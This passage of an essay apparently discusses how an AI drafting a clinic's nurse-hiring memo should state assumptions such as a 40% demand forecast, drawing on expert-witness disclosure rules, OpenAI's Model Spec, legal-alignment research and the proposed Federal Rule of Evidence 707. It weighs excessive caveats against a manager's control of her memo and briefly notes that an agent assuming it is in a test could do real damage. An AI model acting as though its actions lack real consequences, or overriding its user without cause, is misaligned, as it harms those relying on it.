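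Asking matters more if the AI will act instead of write. If the manager tells an AI agent to advertise 20 jobs, it can't make the advertisements conditional on next year's demand. It could advertise the 5 jobs the clinic needs to fill whether demand rises 10% or 40%, and ask her about the other 15.

OpenAI is already strict about one assumption that an agent might make. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if someone has described the task as a simulation. A model that wrongly assumes it is in a test could do real damage, but the opposite mistake will usually just make it too careful.

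### Three versions of the memo

In the first version, the manager tells the AI that she based the 40% on patient numbers from last spring and that nobody else has looked at it. The figure is unverified, so the memo could begin:

> The clinic needs 20 more nurses if demand rises 40% next year, as management expects, and 5 more if it rises 10%. The 40% is the manager's estimate from last spring's patient numbers, and nobody else has checked it. Both staffing figures assume that all 50 current nurses stay and have no time to spare.

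If she hadn't answered the question, the AI should write only that the 40% comes from management and that the calculation assumes it is correct. It shouldn't write that nobody has checked the figure, because a consultant might have.

In the second version, she asks for a budget exercise at 40% growth. She has stipulated the figure, and the memo needs only a label:

> Budget exercise, assuming 40% growth: 20 more nurses, at $1.8 million a year.

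The label protects anyone she later forwards the memo to.

In the third version, she attaches the consultant's forecast of 14%. The AI should tell her about the mismatch before it writes anything. If she misheard the consultant, the memo can use 14% and recommend 7 hires. But a forecast is much weaker evidence than the data recorder in the van case, and she may have a good reason to disagree with it. The memo could then give both:

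> The consultant forecasts 14% growth, which would require 7 more nurses. Management expects 40%, because a competitor is closing, which would require 20.

If the AI can't reach her, it should write the memo with both figures and put the 14% first, because that is the only figure with any evidence.

All three versions keep the condition close to the number of nurses. An expert's report to a court normally stays whole, in a file with the other side's reports, but people copy parts of office documents into other documents. An assistant may copy a single sentence of the memo onto a slide, and the board may see only the slide. A footnote or a message in the chat would probably be lost, but an "if" in the same sentence as the 20 has a good chance of being copied with it. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in its earlier Spec the related problem that a model inside another company's software has "no way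 of knowing" how its output relates to what an end user sees.

Before finishing, the AI should check every place where the 40% or the 20 appears, including headings and charts. A chart line labelled "Demand next year" presents the forecast as fact, and changing the label to "Demand next year (management estimate)" fixes this. In court, the other side can object when a witness slips from assuming a fact to asserting it, but readers of a memo are unlikely to object.

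### What the board can do with the figures

The AI can show how the result changes in a short table, again at $90,000 a nurse.

| Growth in demand | Nurses needed | Unneeded posts if the clinic hires 20 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 | $1.35 million |
| 14% | 7 | 13 | $1.17 million |
| 25% | 13 | 7 | $630,000 |
| 40% | 20 | 0 | $0 |

The table shows only the cost of hiring too many nurses. If the board hires 5 and demand rises 40%, the clinic is 15 short and may have to pay for agency staff or cancel appointments. Let *S* be the yearly cost of each missing nurse and *p* the probability of 40% growth, and suppose for simplicity that growth will be either 40% or 10% and that the board can't adjust later. Then

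expected cost of hiring 20 = (1 − *p*) × 15 × $90,000

expected cost of hiring 5 = *p* × 15 × *S*

Hiring 20 is cheaper if *p* is greater than 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + *S*). If a missing nurse costs $180,000, the board should hire 20 if it thinks 40% growth is more than one-third likely. If a missing nurse costs $30,000, it should hire 20 only if it thinks that growth is more than 75% likely.

The AI's arithmetic gives the board no information about *p*. If the memo states the 40% as fact, it in effect sets *p* to 1, and hiring 20 then looks right whatever *S* is. If the memo says that the 40% is an assumption, the board can judge *p* for itself, as a jury judges the facts an expert has assumed. But a jury hears evidence about those facts, and the board may hear none.

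### When no caveat is needed

Talking points for a student's practice debate on school uniforms don't need a warning that the evidence is disputed. The audience will know that the student was assigned a side, and an opponent will argue the other. A practice debate is closer to a trial than the clinic is, because it has two sides and usually a judge.

The student has stipulated which side to argue, but not the facts. If the AI writes that uniforms cut bullying by 30% in one school district, that must be a real result, because the audience will take it as one. If the student later offers the talking points to the school's newsletter as an article, readers won't know they were written for a debate, so the AI should treat the request as a new task.

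Stories and physics problems with frictionless surfaces don't need a caveat either. An assumption that would barely change the answer can also go unmentioned.

### Too many caveats

The obvious objection to the procedure is that it will fill documents with caveats that nobody reads. Users do complain about unnecessary caveats, and OpenAI's release notes for the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant listed fewer of them among the improvements. A board member who is used to skipping pointless warnings will probably also skip an important one, such as the warning about the 40%.

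The same release note counts less "overly declarative phrasing" as an improvement, and "demand will rise 40%" is a good example. Caveats and overconfident statements are both faults, and the AI can often fix one without causing the other. Adding "if demand rises 40%, as management expects" to the recommendation takes seven words.

The objection is stronger for a task with many material assumptions, such as a financial model of the clinic, which might have forty. The AI would have to rank them by how much they change the result. In the hiring memo, the growth forecast can change the answer by 15 nurses, spare capacity by 6 and departures by 5, so the forecast belongs in the first sentence and the others can follow in a single line. In the financial model, most of the forty would have to go in an appendix, which some readers will never open.

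### The manager's right to her own memo

The other objection is that the memo belongs to the manager. Her name is on it, and she has to persuade the board. She may feel that an assistant who weakens her case without being asked has overstepped, much as a politician would if a speechwriter inserted doubts into a speech. OpenAI's warning against "substituting its own judgment" seems to support her.

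The AI is only writing a draft, and she can delete anything before she sends it. If she deletes the caveat, at least she does so knowingly. The board members also have decisions to make, and concern for human agency should extend to them.

If she tells the AI to leave the caveat out of the first version of the memo, it can comply honestly by writing in her voice: "I expect demand to rise 40%, so I recommend hiring 20 nurses." This is true if she does expect it, and the board can tell whose forecast it is. The memo is more forceful, but it no longer looks as if an analysis has confirmed her number.

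It would be different if she asked the AI to hide the consultant's 14%. The board would then be deciding on 13 extra posts, or $1.17 million a year, without the only outside evidence available. An expert witness in an English court could not agree to this, because experts must not leave out material facts that count against their opinions. The AI could still write the manager's case for 40%, but it should decline to call 40% the best available forecast or to imply that no other forecast exists. The board might take the AI's output for an analysis, which it would not do with a word processor's, so the AI should not simply write whatever the manager asks. This holds even though, as a strong believer in user autonomy might point out, the manager answers to her board for what she leaves out.

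### Legal concepts in AI alignment

The procedure is a small example of a wider proposal. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on using law to design AI systems that behave safely and ethically. They describe three approaches:

- An AI can follow the content of legal rules as if it were a person, for example by not making fraudulent claims when it markets a product.
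- It can borrow the methods that lawyers use to interpret rules, which may help in situations its instructions didn't foresee.
- Designers can use legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for problems of reliability, trust and cooperation.

The procedure mostly takes the third approach, since the rules for expert witnesses don't bind the clinic's AI.

Kolt and colleagues argue for law mainly on the ground of legitimacy. Democratic institutions make laws through public and accountable processes, while AI companies write their own specifications with little public input. This is a good argument for an AI that obeys the law against fraud, but a weaker one for the procedure. The disclosure rules were approved for trials, where a judge and an opposing lawyer would be present, and nobody has approved a version for office memos. The procedure therefore has to be justified by how it helps readers.

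Someone also has to choose which jurisdiction's law an AI should follow. An AI modelled on the federal Rule 705 could wait for someone to ask about its assumptions, while one modelled on the English practice direction would state them in the memo. The English rule suits the clinic better because the board has no cross-examiner to ask about them.

Some legal concepts don't transfer well to AI. Kolt and colleagues give intent as an example of a human concept that may not be appropriate for AI. A model could end every memo with the statement of truth that English experts sign, but no court could hold the model in contempt if the statement were false. The procedure leaves the statement out because it would reassure the board without protecting the board.

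Legal alignment is also no complete solution. Kolt and colleagues call it a "lower bound" that should complement other methods.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have been working on the reverse problem of how courts should treat machine output. A party could offer an AI's analysis as evidence without calling an expert to explain it, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. Under the draft of Rule 707 that Law360 printed, a judge could admit such machine-generated evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements for expert opinion. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments.

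Suppose the clinic sues the consultant over a bad forecast and offers an AI's calculation that the surplus nurses cost it $1.35 million. Under the proposed rule, the clinic would have to show that the calculation more likely than not rested on sufficient facts. The consultant's lawyer could point out that the calculation assumes the clinic kept all 15 surplus nurses for a full year. The rule would have encouraged anyone who expected to use an AI's analysis in court to record its assumptions, but it would not have covered the memo if it was used only in the boardroom.

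The proposal was open for public comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many about the rule's scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" would include any computer printout. The American Association for Justice also thought the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

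One objection also applies to the procedure for the clinic's AI. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing, a critic argued that judges should not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to machines, and that the committee should write standards for machines directly. Rule 702 asks whether an expert has applied a method reliably to the facts, but when a language model writes a memo, it is not obvious what its method is. Stating an assumption beside a conclusion needs less translation, because a reader who doesn't know how the model works can still check whether the assumption is stated.

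The advisory committee discussed the comments on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance the rule. Proskauer reports that in June the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, sent the proposal back for revision and further study, along with separate work on deepfakes. The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio.
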